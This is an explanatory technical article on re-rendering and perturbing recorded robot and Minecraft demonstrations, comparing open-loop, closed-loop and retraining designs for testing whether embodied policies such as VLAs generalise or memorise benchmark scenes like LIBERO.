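# Re-rendering and perturbing recorded demonstrations to test whether embodied agents generalise

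## What re-rendering a demonstration means and why anyone does it

Re-rendering a demonstration means taking a recording of someone doing a task and producing new observations from it under changed settings. The same robot arm lifts the same bowl, but in dimmer light; the same player walks up to the same tree, but the camera sits a metre further back. One reason to do this is to find out what an agent has picked up from its training recordings. When the behaviour stays fixed and one part of the picture changes, a change in the agent's output most likely comes from that part. (Only most likely, because drawing the pictures a second time can alter them slightly by itself. A careful study therefore includes an unmodified re-render, a copy from the same process with nothing changed on purpose.)

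The agents are embodied: a robot, or a character in a 3D game, that receives images and has to act step by step in a physical or simulated world. Its policy is the learned function that maps observations, and sometimes an instruction, to actions. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions by a person or a scripted expert doing a task. The plainest way to get from demonstrations to a policy is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning with the demonstrator's actions as the right answers. For a single task $T$ with a set of demonstrations $D$, the objective that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use comes down to

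$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{t} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};\,T),\; a_t\big)\right]$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at that step, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that grows as the action predicted by the policy $\pi$ differs more from $a_t$.

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is built on a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs robot actions. Much of the testing happens in a simulator, a program that keeps the full state of a small world (where every object is, how each joint bends, what the player carries), updates that state under physical or game rules, and draws pictures of it. Because drawing is a separate step, an experimenter who has saved the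 state can later move the lamp or the camera and draw the scene again. This is called re-rendering, and it can't be done with plain video.

### What a high score on familiar scenes leaves open

The behavioural cloning objective penalises wrong actions, but not right actions based on the wrong cues. Suppose that in every demonstration of a task, a wooden cabinet stands on the left and a bowl sits near the middle of the table. One policy might locate the bowl and steer the gripper to it. Another might respond to the cabinet and replay roughly the motion that always went with it. Both reach a low loss, and both will lift the bowl as long as it stays about where it was. The second policy has memorised, meaning that its actions depend on cues that identify a training scene or trajectory, and not on the variables that the task depends on. Testing both policies on a thousand more scenes of the same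 kind would not tell them apart, because it would only measure more precisely a success rate that either policy could achieve.

LIBERO, the standard case, is a simulated benchmark of 130 robot-manipulation tasks. For each task, human experts recorded 50 demonstrations by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which one policy learns tasks one after another and the experimenter checks how much it forgets. Testing on the training tasks is right for that purpose, because the experimenter can only measure forgetting on tasks the policy has learned.

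The trouble began when VLA researchers adopted the benchmark as a general scoreboard. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, who call it the most widely adopted evaluation suite for such models, wrote down what differs between a training task and its test version. They describe a task by its instruction $l$, visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, objects $\mathcal{O}$, initial placement of the objects $R_0$, and a rule $G$ that decides whether the robot has succeeded. In these terms, the standard protocol turns a training task into a test task as follows:

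$$(l,\, G,\, \mathcal{O},\, \mathcal{W},\, R_0)\;\longrightarrow\;(l,\, G,\, \mathcal{O},\, \mathcal{W},\, R_0+\delta)$$

Only the placement changes, and the shift $\delta$ is very small. Liu and colleagues print the scene file for one task, in which the robot opens the top drawer of a cabinet and puts a bowl in it. The bowl always has the same rotation and starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units on a side. The cabinet's square is 0.02 units on a side. If the units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, the bowl starts at most 2.5 centimetres from the centre of its square along either axis. A gripper that always heads for the centre may well come close enough to pick it up.

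The instruction has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of encoding task descriptions as numbers with a fourth that encoded only a label such as "Task 5". They found no statistically significant difference between the four on the benchmark's ten long tasks. They explain that the sentence embeddings served mainly to tell the tasks apart. The learner was a small network from before the VLA era, so the result does not carry over directly to current models, but it does show that a learner can get by on this benchmark using the instruction only as a label.

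Zhou and colleagues then changed more than the placement, and the scores of three VLAs (OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5) fell from above 90% to at or near zero under several of the changes. With objects in new positions, though, pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks where the other two scored nothing. Failure at new positions is also ambiguous evidence of memorisation. OpenVLA and pi0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, which is eight times the reach of the bowl's starting square in the scene file above, but a policy that had learned to locate bowls only within a small patch of table could fail there too. Stronger evidence came from removing the target object. The arm still went to the usual spot and closed on air, which a limited range of learned positions doesn't explain.

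Re-rendering is most useful for label-preserving changes, which leave the recorded actions correct. Dimming a lamp is one example, but moving an object changes the right action, so the old demonstration no longer shows what to do. When a change is label-preserving, one recording yields a pair of image sequences that differ in a known way and share the same correct actions. The experimenter can then test a policy on both sequences frame by frame.

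### The MineRL proposal

The idea of doing this at scale with human recordings dates at least from *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a dataset of people playing Minecraft, a 3D game in which players dig up blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools. The dataset holds over 60 million state-action pairs, one for each tick of the game's clock. The stated total is more than 500 hours of play, though 60 million ticks at 20 a second come to about 830 hours. The play covers six kinds of task, from chopping trees to obtaining a diamond, and comes from 1,002 player sessions on a public server.

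Guss and colleagues' dataset was distinctive because it was recorded as packets, the messages that pass between a player's computer and the server, rather than as video of the screen. A plugin in each player's game saved these packets, which hold enough information to reconstruct what the player saw and did. The group could therefore feed a session back into the game and render it again. They released four versions of the data, all rendered from the same play, at two resolutions and with two sets of surface textures.

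In a paragraph about their own plans for extending the platform, the authors then suggested "large-scale generalization studies" by repeated re-rendering. They listed three groups of changes:

- altered lighting, camera positions (from the player's eyes or from elsewhere) and other video settings;
- artificial noise in observations, rewards and actions;
- a rearranged game hierarchy, with the functions and meanings of game items swapped.

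The paper devotes only that one sentence to the idea. It doesn't specify a design or a measure of success, and it reports no such study. Its experiments test three reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and reward, and one behavioural cloning method on tree chopping and navigation, to show how hard the tasks are and how much the human data helps.

The list also groups changes that affect a demonstration in very different ways. New lighting leaves the recorded actions correct. Noise in the rewards doesn't affect a behavioural cloning policy, which never uses them, but it matters a good deal to a reinforcement learner. Noise added to the recorded actions corrupts the actions that are supposed to serve as correct answers. If stone took on the function of wood, a recording of someone chopping a tree to make planks would show the wrong actions. "Re-render and compare" works unchanged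 only for changes like new lighting. The others need either a new source of correct actions or a different question.

No published study appears to have carried out the full proposal. MineRL's own page of related work, *Links to papers and projects*, lists no such study, but this is weak evidence because the page depends on authors adding their own papers. The closest work comes from the MineRL group itself, whose members ran competitions on the dataset. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (Houghton, Milani and colleagues, 2020) describes replaying the recorded game actions in a visually altered Minecraft and capturing the new video, which produced two datasets with the same content and a different look. The organisers altered more than the look in the final rounds of the 2019 and 2020 contests. According to *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning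 competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021), they remapped textures, randomised the effects of actions and changed the game's dynamics, which covers a good part of the 2019 list. But they made all the changes together and gave each team one score, so the results cannot show which changes lowered which teams' scores.

Other groups applied the item-swapping idea by changing the rules for live agents, without re-rendering human play. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) changes which materials an item requires, or which action produces it, to test whether agents can overcome their prior beliefs about the game. *Mars* (2024) presents an open-world game in which mining a resource may yield something unexpected.

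Limited access may partly explain the gap. The released MineRL files hold video, actions and a log of non-visual game features, but the re-rendering the authors had in mind works from the packets. When the MineRL team announced version 0.3.1 of its software for the 2020 competition, it still described its recording and pipeline code as closed-source, and said much of it would be released in the coming months. A public backup of parts of the data, *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024), lists the video feed and actions but not packets. An outsider who wanted to run the 2019 study today might have to record new play first.

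### Three aims that share the same tools

People alter demonstrations for three purposes, and a result obtained for one of them is poor evidence for the others.

The most common purpose is probably to enlarge the training data. Recording demonstrations is slow, and changing the lighting turns one into several without more human labour. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, do this for real camera footage, where no simulator state exists. They estimate the shapes and surface materials in the first frame of a demonstration, render that frame under new light sources, and use a video-generating model to carry the new lighting through the remaining frames. Since the goal is a better policy, nobody needs to know which alteration helped, and mixing them all is fine, even desirable. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a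 recent related example from game playing, though it alters live practice environments instead of recordings. It trained agents by reinforcement learning in sixteen synthetic games while randomising appearance, camera, scene layout and control response all at once. The smaller of its two agents went from 10.5% to 38.3% success on 300 Minecraft tasks, none of which belonged to the practice games. The headline comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the randomised camera, or separate the effect of randomisation from that of the extra practice.

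To test a trained policy, the experimenter instead freezes it, changes one perturbation factor at a time, and compares the results. Re-rendered recordings alone allow only an open-loop test, in which the policy receives fixed frames and the experimenter checks its predicted actions against the recorded ones. Counting successes requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect what it observes next, so the experimenter needs a running simulator with the same change built in. LIBERO-PRO's scores come from closed-loop tests. Neither kind of test measures generalisation if the altered scenes were already in the training set. A group that trains on re-lit demonstrations and then reports success under the same range of lighting has the same problem as LIBERO, because it has measured how well the policy fits its training data.

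Experimenters can also test the learning method itself. They alter the demonstrations and the environment together, discard the old policy, and train a new one from scratch on the altered pair. Houghton and colleagues argued for judging competition entries this way, by their learning procedures rather than their finished agents. They were mainly worried about entries that nobody could reproduce and entries with hand-written knowledge of Minecraft. If the organisers repaint the trees, a rule such as "walk towards brown vertical things" stops working, but a procedure that learns from the data will learn the new colour.

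A good result of this last kind does not show that a trained policy generalises. Suppose a behavioural cloning method learns to chop green trees from green demonstrations and, after retraining, blue trees from blue ones. The method has passed the test, but the policy it produced from the green demonstrations may still fail on blue trees, and the retraining experiment would not reveal this.

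## How to choose the study design

An experimenter who has a trained policy and a set of demonstrations re-rendered in dim light can use them in three ways. She can compare the policy's predictions on the normal and dim frames, which may take only minutes but gives the results that are easiest to misread. She can let the policy act in a dim copy of the scene and count successes. Or she can train new policies under one lighting condition and test them under another, which takes far longer. The three tests can give contradictory results.

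### Three designs and their gaps

Let $r_0$ be the unmodified re-render and $r_1$ the same process with one factor changed. Let $o_t^{r}$ be the image of the recorded state at step $t$, rendered under setting $r$.

Design A is the open-loop test, run on a frozen policy $\pi$ with held-out demonstrations, which the policy never trained on. Its average error under one setting, and the generalisation gap between the two settings, are

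$$E(r)=\operatorname*{mean}_{t}\; d\big(\pi(o^{r}_{\le t}),\,a_t\big),\qquad G_A=E(r_1)-E(r_0)$$

where $d$ is a distance between actions. This gap can miss a real change. If dim light moves a prediction from 1 cm left of the recorded action to 1 cm right of it, the error stays at 1 cm and $G_A$ is zero. So it is worth measuring the shift in the prediction too:

$$\Delta=\operatorname*{mean}_{t}\; d\big(\pi(o^{r_1}_{\le t}),\,\pi(o^{r_0}_{\le t})\big)$$

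The shift doesn't involve the recorded action, and it is always at least as large as the size of the gap. Many current policies generate actions partly at random, so the same frame gives a different action on each run. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) handled this by starting both runs from the same random numbers.

Using held-out recordings matters. Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap real robot arm (*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*). The policies trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but did worst on the robot.

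Design A supports a conclusion such as "dim light moves this policy's output by 4 mm in situations that the demonstrator encountered", but it doesn't establish that a 4 mm shift matters.

Design B is the closed-loop test. With $S(\pi,r)$ as the probability that the frozen policy completes the task in an environment drawn under $r$, the gap is

$$G_B=S(\pi,r_0)-S(\pi,r_1)$$

Both runs should use the same starting scenes. In *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) placed clutter around the edge of the workspace in LIBERO, and a fine-tuned OpenVLA policy's success rate fell from 98% to 65%. This result applies only to that policy in that simulator, and it doesn't show whether the policy lacked training on clutter or whether the cluttered scenes are hard for any policy.

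Design C, the retraining study, can separate those explanations. Write $S_{i\to j}$ for the success rate of a policy trained on demonstrations rendered under $r_i$ and tested under $r_j$. Then

$$G_C=S_{1\to 1}-S_{0\to 1}$$

Comparing a policy trained without the variation to one trained with it, both in the changed environment, cancels out that environment's difficulty. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, 2025), success at putting away a hammer fell from 48 runs in 50 to 29 when the table height varied, but a policy trained on varied heights succeeded in only 33. Missing training data alone therefore doesn't explain most of the drop, and varied heights may be harder to learn.

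The other form of design C trains a policy $\pi_K$ on $K$ renderings and tests it on a set $R$ of renderings that it has never met:

$$G_K=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S(\pi_K,r_k)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{r\in R}\,S(\pi_K,r)$$

One trained policy is not enough to support a conclusion about a training method and its data. Cowling trained the SmolVLA model four times on the same 200 demonstrations, and the four copies got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials.

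### Testing both an irrelevant and a relevant change

A policy should keep its action when an irrelevant part of the scene changes, and alter it when a relevant part does. Re-rendering a recording under label-preserving changes tests only the first requirement. A policy that always outputs the same action gets a perfect result, with $\Delta=0$ and $G_A=0$, although its large error $E(r_0)$ would expose it. A policy that ignores the camera and continues a memorised motion from the robot's joint angles is harder to detect. It passes because re-rendering doesn't change the joint angles, and its error may also be low.

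Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, define both requirements by comparing action distributions. For an observation $o$ and instruction $l$, a robust policy keeps

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o,l)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o^{\text{pres}},l)\big)\ \text{small and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o,l)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o^{\text{alt}},l)\big)\ \text{large}$$

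where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The view $o^{\text{pres}}$ has a different background and no distracting objects. For $o^{\text{alt}}$, they move or turn the target object in the simulator and render the scene again. Peng and colleagues use the two quantities to train policies. For a test, "large" is too weak a requirement, because a policy that lurches in the wrong direction meets it. If the bowl moves 5 cm to the left, the place where the gripper closes should also move about 5 cm to the left. Checking this on fixed frames requires a new correct action, from a scripted expert for example, whereas in a closed loop the simulator's success rule does the checking.

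Testing only changes that should not affect the policy's behaviour can make it seem to generalise much better than it does. Liu, You and colleagues changed the illumination for pi0.5 on one group of LIBERO tasks, and successes fell from 98 to 89 out of 100. When they swapped the target object instead, successes fell from 197 to 68 out of 200. They recommend testing each scene under three conditions: the original instruction, a rewording of it, and an instruction for a different task. For the last condition, their main measure is how often the policy still completes the old task. A lower rate is better, but a policy that froze would also score low, so a study should also report the new task's success rate.

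Other groups have changed one input and kept the rest fixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) kept LIBERO's starting state but replaced the instruction with one for another task in the same scene. The OpenVLA-based policy ignored the instruction where the layout of the objects predicted the task. *LA4VLA* (2026) used fixed frames and kept the instruction and robot state, but removed the image or replaced it with a conflicting one.

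### Why a small action error can go with failure

In an open-loop test, a mistake doesn't affect later frames, because they come from the recording. When the policy controls the robot, a gripper that has drifted 5 mm to the left takes its next picture from there, and the following prediction may be slightly worse. Malili cites a theoretical result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, with continuous actions, the ratio of a smooth, deterministic imitator's execution error to its error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Errors don't always grow, because a policy that notices the bowl off to one side can steer back. *Imagination Needs the Right History* (2026) suggests that once the robot reacts to what it sees, an arm that is 4 mm off might recover, while an error of only 0.2° in the hand might grow.

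Action error also penalises harmless differences. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must grasp a bottle accurately but can then carry it high or low. The carrying phase fills much of the recording and dominates the average error. On two real tasks, towel folding and unplugging, different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. In two of the four comparisons on these tasks, policies with higher error tended to perform better. Re-rendering removes part of this problem, because a policy's habitual deviations from the demonstrator enter both $E(r_0)$ and $E(r_1)$ and largely cancel. But if the new lighting makes the policy carry the bottle by another good route, that change still counts as damage in $G_A$.

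Recordings also don't show the states that a faulty policy gets into. Cowling's most common failure was an arm that never left its rest position. Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that generates actions by removing noise step by step, failed this way in 96% of trials when its training recordings included the demonstrator's idle first moments. No held-out demonstration can contain this failure, because the demonstrator always started moving eventually. Cutting the idle moments from the training data raised success from 2 trials in 40 to 34 in 70, an improvement that the validation figures did not predict.

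### How well action error has predicted success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving networks in a simulator and compared their steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips they completed. Among the better half of the models, the correlation was only 0.39 in magnitude. It rose to 0.54 when the validation drives included deliberate steering disturbances, and to 0.77 with frames from two extra cameras facing 30 degrees left and right, which show roughly what a car would see after veering off course. Of two networks with similar error, one crashed in every trial, typically at a badly timed turn, while the other finished most trips. The group was surprised that adding up errors over successive steps, which should catch a steady drift, didn't improve the correlation.

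In more recent results for robot arms, the relationship between error and success ranges from nearly ideal to reversed. The ideal rank correlation is −1, since lower error should go with higher success. *WorldToken* (2026) reports −0.98 across 50 policies in simulated kitchens. The policies shared one architecture and differed in size, training run and number of demonstrations, from 50 to 2,900 per task. Even there, small differences in error were unreliable. Giving the policy ten past observations instead of five lowered its error from 0.138 to 0.132, but also lowered its success rate from 50.7% to 48.3%. *The Great March 100* (2026) also found that lower error went with higher success across three models on real robots.

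*AutoEval* (2025), however, found only a weak relation across five policies on a real robot. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.61 across 27 policies. It strengthened to −0.87 when they measured error only at moments such as grasping, and corrected for timing and for how the robot executes its predictions. Among five of those policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error ranked them in almost the reverse order, with a correlation of +0.90.

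In a study of 930 real trials, Cowling found the same +0.90 correlation between error and success across five kinds of model, each trained on 200 demonstrations. The kind with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Part of this correlation comes from scoring the models over different numbers of future steps. However, SmolVLA and pi0.5 were scored over the same number of steps and had nearly equal errors, yet they succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. Within each kind, lower error went with higher success, but the relationship was no stronger than the number of training demonstrations alone would produce.

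So action error can track large improvements within one family of policies, but it is a poor basis for choosing between architectures or close rivals. None of these studies tested whether the gap $G_A$ predicts the gap $G_B$, which is the most important question for a re-rendering study. The nearest evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who changed the background and table texture in both the validation recordings and the test scenes. Under these changes, ordinary action error correlated with success at −0.68, and choosing the policy with the lowest error would have given a success rate 12.5 percentage points below that of the best policy. Their restricted error correlated no better, at −0.66, but choosing by it would have reduced the shortfall to 1.4 points.

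### Pseudo-simulation

Driving researchers have fixed some of the weaknesses of open-loop tests without building a full closed loop. One fix is to score the planned path on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making enough progress, instead of on its distance from the human driver's path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for both kinds of measure. Distance from the human path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance across seven systems. (They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs in their table give about −0.14.) A rule-based score correlated with closed-loop performance at 0.90 across eight systems, but it overrated a very cautious one, which lost points for slowness when it had to drive whole routes.

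Rules don't help with states missing from the recording. For that, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, re-render real drives from positions where the car never was. They first reconstruct each scene in 3D from its camera images and laser scans. The test then has two stages:

1. The planner receives a real frame and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation follows the path to an endpoint $\hat{x}$, and the rules give it a score $s_1$.
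2. The planner receives pictures rendered in advance from positions $x^i$ around the point that the human driver reached, up to 2 metres to either side and at various distances along the road. It plans again from each, and the rules give scores $s_2^i$.

Positions near the planner's own endpoint count most:

$$s=s_1\sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i,\qquad \hat{w}^i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

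A planner that drifts left is tested mainly on whether it can recover from the left. Because all the images exist beforehand, the test needs about 13 planner calls per scene, compared with 80 for the eight-second closed-loop run it imitates. Across 83 planners, the test score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with about 70% for the best single-stage score.

We can learn little about the rendered images from that comparison, because the closed-loop simulator gave the planners the true positions of everything. The group tested the rendering separately with a camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on real frames, 61.0 on re-renders from the original positions and 44.2 on the displaced views. Rendering alone therefore lowered the score by 1.3 points. Most of the further 16.8-point drop on the displaced views probably reflects the planner's trouble with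 unfamiliar positions, although the displaced scenes also come four seconds later in the drive.

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) places this method between open-loop and fully closed-loop testing. A tabletop version looks feasible for reaching and positioning. Grasping would be harder, because a rule would have to predict from a planned motion whether the fingers will hold the object. In *VRBench* (2026), a plan for putting cake in a mixing bowl scored 99.61 offline, but the cake slipped out of the gripper in simulation.

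### An example where the designs disagree

In this invented case, a gripper has to come down within 2 cm of a bowl's centre. At each step it moves sideways by 40% of the distance to where the policy locates the bowl. Each recording has 10 frames of approach and 30 of descent, during which the demonstrator's gripper is already above the bowl. Three policies succeed every time in normal light, and dim light affects them differently:

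- The steady policy uses only the camera, and now locates the bowl 3 cm too far left.
- The leaning policy has the same camera fault, but during the descent it gives the camera a quarter of the weight and the gripper's own position three quarters. In the recordings, after all, the gripper was above the bowl by then.
- The jittery policy locates the bowl 3 cm too far left or right, at random in each frame.

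| Policy | Open-loop shift $\Delta$ | Closed-loop success in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.2 cm | 0% |
| Leaning | 0.5 cm | 0% |
| Jittery | 1.2 cm | about 78% |

Design A makes the leaning policy look more than twice as robust as the others, because the recorded gripper is in the right place and shifts the prediction towards it. When that policy controls the gripper itself, the approach has already taken the gripper 3 cm to the left, so the gripper's position matches the camera's error. The jittery policy's errors mostly cancel out. In Design C, the experimenter retrains the steady policy on dim recordings, which pair the same pictures with correct actions. The policy can then learn to correct a constant offset, because the dim scene still contains enough information to do so.

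In Malili, which used numerical object positions instead of images, policies trained on noisy positions learned to rely on the robot's own state. They responded weakly to shifted position readings on recorded frames (open loop). In closed loop, all 15 policies that passed the study's checks followed a constant shift more strongly than their open-loop response implied. For Diffusion Policy on a task of moving a can, success with perfect readings fell from 100% to 88%, 65% and 22% as open-loop sensitivity fell. Training noise increased as sensitivity fell, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the failures.

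### Matching the question to the design

Design A is a good way to screen many changes and find the frames where a policy reacts to them. Showing that the policy still works requires design B. Without a simulator, design B needs a real robot or a learned substitute. *PiL-World* (2026), for example, lets the policy act inside a video-generating model. Its estimates differed from the real success rates by 12.0%, compared with 63.2% for an earlier method.

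| Question | Design | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does this change affect the policy's output, and at which moments? | A | Predictions on changed frames and on the unmodified re-render |
| Does the policy use the object it is supposed to use? | A with a relevant change, then B | The change in its action and the change that the task requires |
| Will this policy still do the task after the change? | B | Success from the same starting scenes, with and without the change |
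| Does it follow a new instruction in a familiar scene? | B with a relevant change | Success on the new task, and how often it still does the old one |
| Which of two policies copes better? | B | Their success rates in the changed environment, beside their normal ones |
| Did it fail for lack of suitable training data? | C | Policies trained with and without the change, both tested with it |
| Does training on several renderings carry over to new ones? | C | Success on the $K$ training renderings and on unseen ones |
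| Can it recover from small deviations, if only recorded drives exist? | Pseudo-simulation | Rule-based scores from the original and displaced positions |

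## How to re-render recordings made in a simulator

Designs A and C both need recorded demonstrations drawn again under new settings. A simulator can do this by replaying a game's network messages, its own stored states or the demonstrator's actions. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $f$ for the simulator's rules of motion and $g_r$ for drawing under setting $r$. During the recording, the simulator computed $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. State replay draws every stored state again, while action replay keeps only the initial state and recomputes the rest:

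$$\text{state replay:}\;\; o^{r}_t=g_r(s_t)\qquad\quad \text{action replay:}\;\; \tilde s_0=s_0,\;\; \tilde s_{t+1}=\tilde f(\tilde s_t,a_t),\;\; \tilde o^{r}_t=g_r(\tilde s_t)$$

The tilde marks a simulation that may differ from the original. Packet replay, the Minecraft method, is closer to state replay because the packets already contain the results of the player's actions.

### Packet replay in MineRL

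Guss and colleagues re-render a session by sending its recorded packets, in order, to a modified version of the client, the program that draws the game on a player's computer. The client rebuilds the terrain and the player's movements from the packets and draws them with whatever textures or lighting the experimenter has set.

The recording must include every packet, since a missing one could leave a hole in the terrain or a tree standing after it was cut down. The client must also support the packet format, which changes between versions of Minecraft.

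Packet replay works well for changing textures, lighting and resolution, and for moderate changes of camera position. A distant camera would show gaps, because the server sends terrain only for the area around the player. Changing the game's rules is harder because, although the pipeline can modify the game state during a replay, the recorded server replies still follow the old rules.

Timing errors may be the most common fault. Version 0.1.16 of the MineRL software corrected an error that had put frames and actions up to 100 ticks, or five seconds, out of step. In one recording, a user of the competition's forum found 145,590 video frames, about two hours of play, but only 11,546 actions, which cover less than ten minutes. Comparing the number of frames and actions would catch that fault, but not the one described in *loopnav finding*, a developer's notes on another Minecraft dataset. There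 the viewer drew each frame about 7.5 seconds late and paired it with the equally late action, so the frames and actions matched, but both were missing the end of the episode.

### State replay in robomimic

LIBERO runs on robosuite, a robot simulation toolkit that uses the MuJoCo physics engine. For each demonstration, robosuite stores a text description of the scene (the model file), the actions, and the full MuJoCo state at each step as a row of numbers. According to robosuite's *Human Demonstrations*, the developers chose to store states instead of images because states take less disk space and make it easy to extract other observations later.

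The extraction script belongs to robomimic, a companion toolkit for training policies. It works like this:

1. Load the scene from the model file.
2. Set the simulator to the stored state $s_t$ without running the physics.
3. Draw the view from each chosen camera, with a depth map if the user wants one.
4. Save the images beside the recorded action $a_t$ and go on to the next state.

To change a factor, the experimenter edits the lamp, texture or camera in the scene before the second step. The robot's behaviour can't drift, because the simulator never computes it. But each rendering adds a full set of images to store. Robomimic's *robosuite Datasets* reports that compressing the images and leaving out duplicate next-step observations shrank one dataset from 2.5 GB to 307 MB, while training time rose from 7 hours to 8.5.

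State replay is unsuitable for testing physical changes. Changing the friction has no effect, and the arm passes through a new obstacle. Adding a movable object also lengthens the state, so the recorded states no longer fit the scene unless the experimenter fills in the new object's values.

RoboVerse's *Tutorial 8*, part of the manual for a toolkit that connects several simulators, lists state replay as a method that always succeeds. Because it succeeds by construction, it provides no evidence that the actions would work in the altered scene. But this guarantee makes state replay a good way to check a success rule. When RoboVerse ported LIBERO, its developers replayed the stored states on all 130 tasks and found no disagreement between their success test and the original.

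A new version of a simulator can be unable to replay old recordings. In Isaac Sim 6.0, NVIDIA's robot simulator, recordings in an older format produce zero steps until the user converts them. *MobilityGen Package and Recordings* recommends converting a copy and replaying at least one recording before deleting the originals.

### Action replay in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) executed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept only the runs that completed the task. They collected 4,000 trajectories for each of five changes (lighting, background textures, camera position, instruction wording and image noise) and 2,400 with objects added to the scene. More than 20,000 of the 22,400 trajectories remained after filtering, and training on them improved a policy's score on their own test. The group left out changes to the target object's pose because the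 automatically generated trajectories were too unreliable.

Action replay needs only the scene description, initial state, actions and controller settings. It can handle changes such as a heavier bowl or an object in the way, because the simulator computes their consequences.

The disadvantage of replaying recorded actions is that small numerical differences can make the simulation drift from the original recording. Robosuite's developers verified exact playback only on the machine that made the recording, and consider it very unlikely to work on another, even one with the same operating system. While the arm moves through free air, an error of a tenth of a millimetre may stay about that size, but at contact it can make a finger slide past the rim of a bowl instead of catching it. The replay then carries on with the next recorded action, without noticing the slip and trying again as a person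 would.

ManiSkill is another robot simulator. Its manual, *Replaying/Converting Trajectories*, warns that action replay can fail on tasks that need high precision or in which objects move relative to the gripper, and requires state replay for these tasks. The same actions also have slightly different results in ManiSkill's CPU and GPU simulations.

A different version of the simulator can change the scene before the first action. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *La-JEPA*, a paper on compact robot policies, that MuJoCo 3.9.0 dislodges the bowl at reset in a LIBERO task that involves picking it up from a ramekin. They therefore rendered and tested under version 3.3.2.

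Of the changes in LIBERO-Plus, only added objects affect the physics. For the others, state replay would have produced the images without losing any demonstrations to drift. State replay is also better for an open-loop test, because both frames at step $t$ show the same state. With action replay, the frames may show different states, in which case part of the measured shift $\Delta$ comes from drift.

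### How 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations became 1,693

Many LIBERO results depend on an action replay first done to get sharper images. LIBERO's images are 128 by 128 pixels, and enlarging them to 256 by 256 gave poor quality. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes executing the stored actions in the simulator and saving new images at the higher resolution. The replay started with 2,000 demonstrations, 50 for each of 40 tasks in four suites.

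They also removed idle actions, or no-ops, which barely move the gripper and don't open or close it. Without this step, the policy froze, as Cowling's Diffusion Policy did. Finally, they dropped every demonstration whose replay failed the simulator's success test, reasoning that imitation learning is designed for successful examples. This removed 307 demonstrations and left 1,693, or about 85%.

In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, a study of wrongly scaled robot actions, Tai (2026) replayed 30 demonstrations from each suite and lost a similar share of them. The table shows both results, with average lengths calculated from the frame counts in *LIBERO-3D*, a dataset that adds depth maps to the OpenVLA team's version.

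| Suite | Kept by the OpenVLA team, of 500 | Average length after filtering | Successful replays in Tai, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 432 (86%) | 123 frames | 26 (87%) |
| Object | 454 (91%) | 148 frames | 28 (93%) |
| Goal | 428 (86%) | 122 frames | 28 (93%) |
| Long | 379 (76%) | 268 frames | 23 (77%) |

The Long suite lost the most, which makes sense because drift has more time to cause a failure in a longer sequence. But the Object demonstrations are longer than the Spatial ones and survived more often, so length can't be the whole explanation.

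The success test does not show why a replay failed. The demonstrator may have failed, or the simulation may have drifted. Removing idle actions may also have caused failures, because a pause gives the arm time to reach its target and objects time to settle. *LIBERO-3D* describes the data as a replay with the no-ops trimmed, which suggests that the simulator never executed them. Only 84 of the surviving episodes have gaps in the middle, and the rest are continuous stretches of the original. Such gaps may have been rare to begin with, or episodes with gaps may have failed more often.

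Clémente and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from the recorded initial states and kept 1,777 demonstrations, 84 more than the OpenVLA team. The number of episodes with gaps is also 84, by coincidence. Their setup may have differed from the OpenVLA team's in several ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm the trimming did. A more direct check is to load each rejected demonstration's stored final state and apply the success test to it. If the state passes, the demonstrator succeeded and the replay went wrong.

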